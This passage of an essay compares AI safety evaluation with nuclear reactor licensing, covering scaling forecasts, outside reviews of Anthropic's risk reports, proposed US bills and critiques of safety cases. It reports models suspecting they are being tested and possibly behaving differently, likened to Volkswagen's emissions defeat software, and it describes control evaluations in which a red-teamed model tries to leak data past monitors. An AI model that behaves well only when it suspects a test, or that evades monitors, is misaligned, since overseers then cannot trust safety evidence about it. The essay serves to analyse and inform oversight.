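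These curves can work over a very wide range. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. By comparison, APEX had 1/192 of the volume of the plant it modelled. But loss is an average over a lot of text and does not determine any particular behaviour. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of whether it won. Larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

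Some sudden improvements in a model's performance come from gains in its reliability at each step of a task. If a task has 50 steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 61%. Developers who measured only completed tasks would see an alarming jump, but those who measured single steps could have predicted it. Measuring single steps helps forecast what a model will be able to do, but is much less helpful for forecasting what it will be inclined to do, for which nobody has an accepted formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in both capabilities and inclinations among the limitations of its argument.

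Developers can reduce the problem by taking smaller steps. They can test a model repeatedly during training, or build one of intermediate size, and stop if its behaviour differs from what they predicted. An engineer at Fort St. Vrain gave similar advice about reactors. The obstacle is mostly commercial, because a developer that takes small steps may fall behind one that takes large ones.

### Models that suspect a test

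Unlike a reactor pump in a test loop, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Safety evidence could be much weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 test runs. The 3/n rule would normally put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 12 would be free of suspicion. In the worst case, where suspicion always produces good behaviour, only those 12 runs count, and they rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

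That is a worst case because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses a second measurement that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reactor applicant that reported a scaling distortion would have to estimate its size and say whether the error was on the safe side.

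Volkswagen fitted some diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that the cars polluted more there. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, but only for failures mild enough to risk in use.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a test as an important sign of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and it could make the same mistake in real use.

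### Unlisted failures and frequent changes

A reactor's safety analysis starts from three safety functions. Developers of a general-purpose agent have no comparable list, because the agent can do much of what a person can do with a computer. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning the company has thought of the dangers that matter. Panels that rank physical phenomena for a reactor have to make a similar claim, but they can draw on the laws of physics and decades of accident research.

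Reactor engineers also fail to foresee some problems, such as the steam that kept emergency water out of Semiscale's core and the loose zirconium at Fermi 1, so AI differs from reactors in degree. An AI developer could address unforeseen failures in the same way as the NRC's policy on digital protection systems, which assumes that a shared software error disables them. The developer would assume that its model will try to cause harm, and show that the sandbox, monitors and limited permissions would stop it.

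*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak data. One team sets up a model to attempt the leak deliberately, and the developer measures how well the safeguards stop it. The developer then has to prove much less about the model and more about the software around it, which engineers understand better. The method works best for an agent with narrow access and is harder to apply to one that millions of customers have connected to their email and bank accounts. The deliberate attempts may also be less skilful than those of a future model.

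Frequent changes to AI systems make every kind of evidence about them go out of date. The AP600 reactor design took more than seven years to go from application to certification, while AI companies release several major models a year. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published reviews in October and November 2026 of the risk from Anthropic's models as of July. By 12 November, Anthropic had already published its safety assessment of Mythos 5.2. Earlier test results may also no longer apply if a developer changes an agent's tools or instructions, even if the model stays the same.

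Reactor companies face the same problem, but AI developers can rerun thousands of automated tests in a day or so. A regulator could require the full set after every significant change, and reserve slower expert reviews for new models or wider permissions. The longest tests, such as months of use at one level of permission, would still be hard to fit between releases.

### What outside reviewers found

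Anthropic's risk reports are the closest AI equivalent to a reactor's safety analysis. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a practice version. They put the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

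In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They needed the company's permission to publish it, although Anthropic removed nothing.

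The NRC accepts a similar argument when it licenses a small research reactor on limited evidence. That argument does not apply to a 1,000-megawatt plant, and it may also stop applying to AI models, which become more capable with each release.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on a different risk, that AI might automate research and speed up its own development. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that this risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. The report had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Under 50.43(e), a correct conclusion would not be enough without adequate evidence. The NRC denied Oklo's application in 2022 for lack of information.

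By November the margin looked smaller. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much fuller access this time, but readers had less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

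Reactor vendors also withhold design details from the public, but NRC staff can see those details and the agency can refuse a licence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to dispute. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it can still judge independently. It has also worked with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. That assessment became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

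### Bills that would require approval

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), described the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward that went only as far as the companies allowed.

By early December Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of them yet law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests the models and when:

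- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the closest to reactor licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before the companies used them internally, as well as before release.
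- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The provision on internal use matters because an agent could do serious harm inside the company that made it. A rule that applied only at release would be like letting a company run a reactor at full power as long as it sold no electricity. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, first released an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then developers would probably have replaced the models that prompted them.

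### Arguments about the comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent supporter of the comparison. He points out that the owner of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before the plant can run, and argues that developers of powerful AI should have to meet a similar requirement. If developers reply that they don't know how to show this, Russell sees that as a reason to delay the system rather than drop the requirement. The early history of reactor regulation only partly supports his argument, since the Atomic Energy Commission licensed large plants before it had good evidence about their emergency cooling.

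Other researchers have tried to work out what the demonstration would contain, usually taking the safety case as their model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes safety cases for advanced AI, drawing on their use in other dangerous industries. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or, for very advanced systems, that other AI systems with proven credibility judge it to be safe.

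According to METR, the case for Anthropic's models in July 2026 depended mostly on the first argument. Goemans and colleagues (2024) made that argument more precise with a template for showing that a model cannot give attackers significant help with hacking. It links each way an attack might happen to a test task, and then to a result that would rule it out. This makes gaps easier to see, but a developer can use the template only while models keep failing the tests.

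Some safety engineers distrust safety cases even in older industries. Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version software experiment with John Knight, has warned that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the writers of its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. METR does some of this when it reviews Anthropic's reports, but at the company's invitation.

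Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection to the comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and think estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. They also warn that strict limits on who may develop AI would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences, such as computer security, that work whatever the source of an attack.

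Engineers can calculate a reactor's decay heat to within a few per cent, and they knew before any commercial plant had an accident that this heat could melt the core. Nobody can measure the worst that an AI model could do in the same way. The incidents of 2026 show that models can act against real people without anyone intending it. But they were far from catastrophic, and restricting internet access, one of AISI's main remedies, is the kind of ordinary precaution that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Their argument is strongest against licensing every model, and weaker against requirements that increase with a model's measured capability, as the NRC's do between a research reactor and a power plant.

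Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, argued in a 2023 paper on AI risk assessment that developers confuse safety with whether a model follows its makers' intentions. In her field, safety means that a system does not cause harm in a defined setting. A reactor licence specifies the site, the power and the fuel, so an analyst can list the hazards and say how well each safeguard must work. The developer of a general-purpose model has defined no such setting, so an analyst can do neither. Khlaaf proposes specifying the conditions of use first, as regulators do for self-driving cars. Analysts could then do a proper safety analysis of a hospital's system for reading X-rays, even if they could not do one for the general model behind it.

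Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West added in a 2025 paper that AI has no accepted limit on risk. They argued that AI companies and some AI safety groups had filled the gap with their own standards, which were weaker than those for other dangerous systems, and that the public should decide how much risk to accept. Anthropic, for example, both chose the scale for its risk ratings and applies it. Its ratings of "low" and "very low" are not probabilities, so nobody can compare them with a reactor designer's claim of one severe accident in 100,000 reactor-years.

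"Reasonable assurance" has no numerical definition either, so the contrast with nuclear power is smaller than it looks. The NRC adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986, when most of today's American plants were already running or under construction. One goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Regulators could calculate this added risk because they had spent more than a decade learning to estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail. An AI regulator could set a limit sooner, but would not yet have a reliable way to tell whether a model met it.
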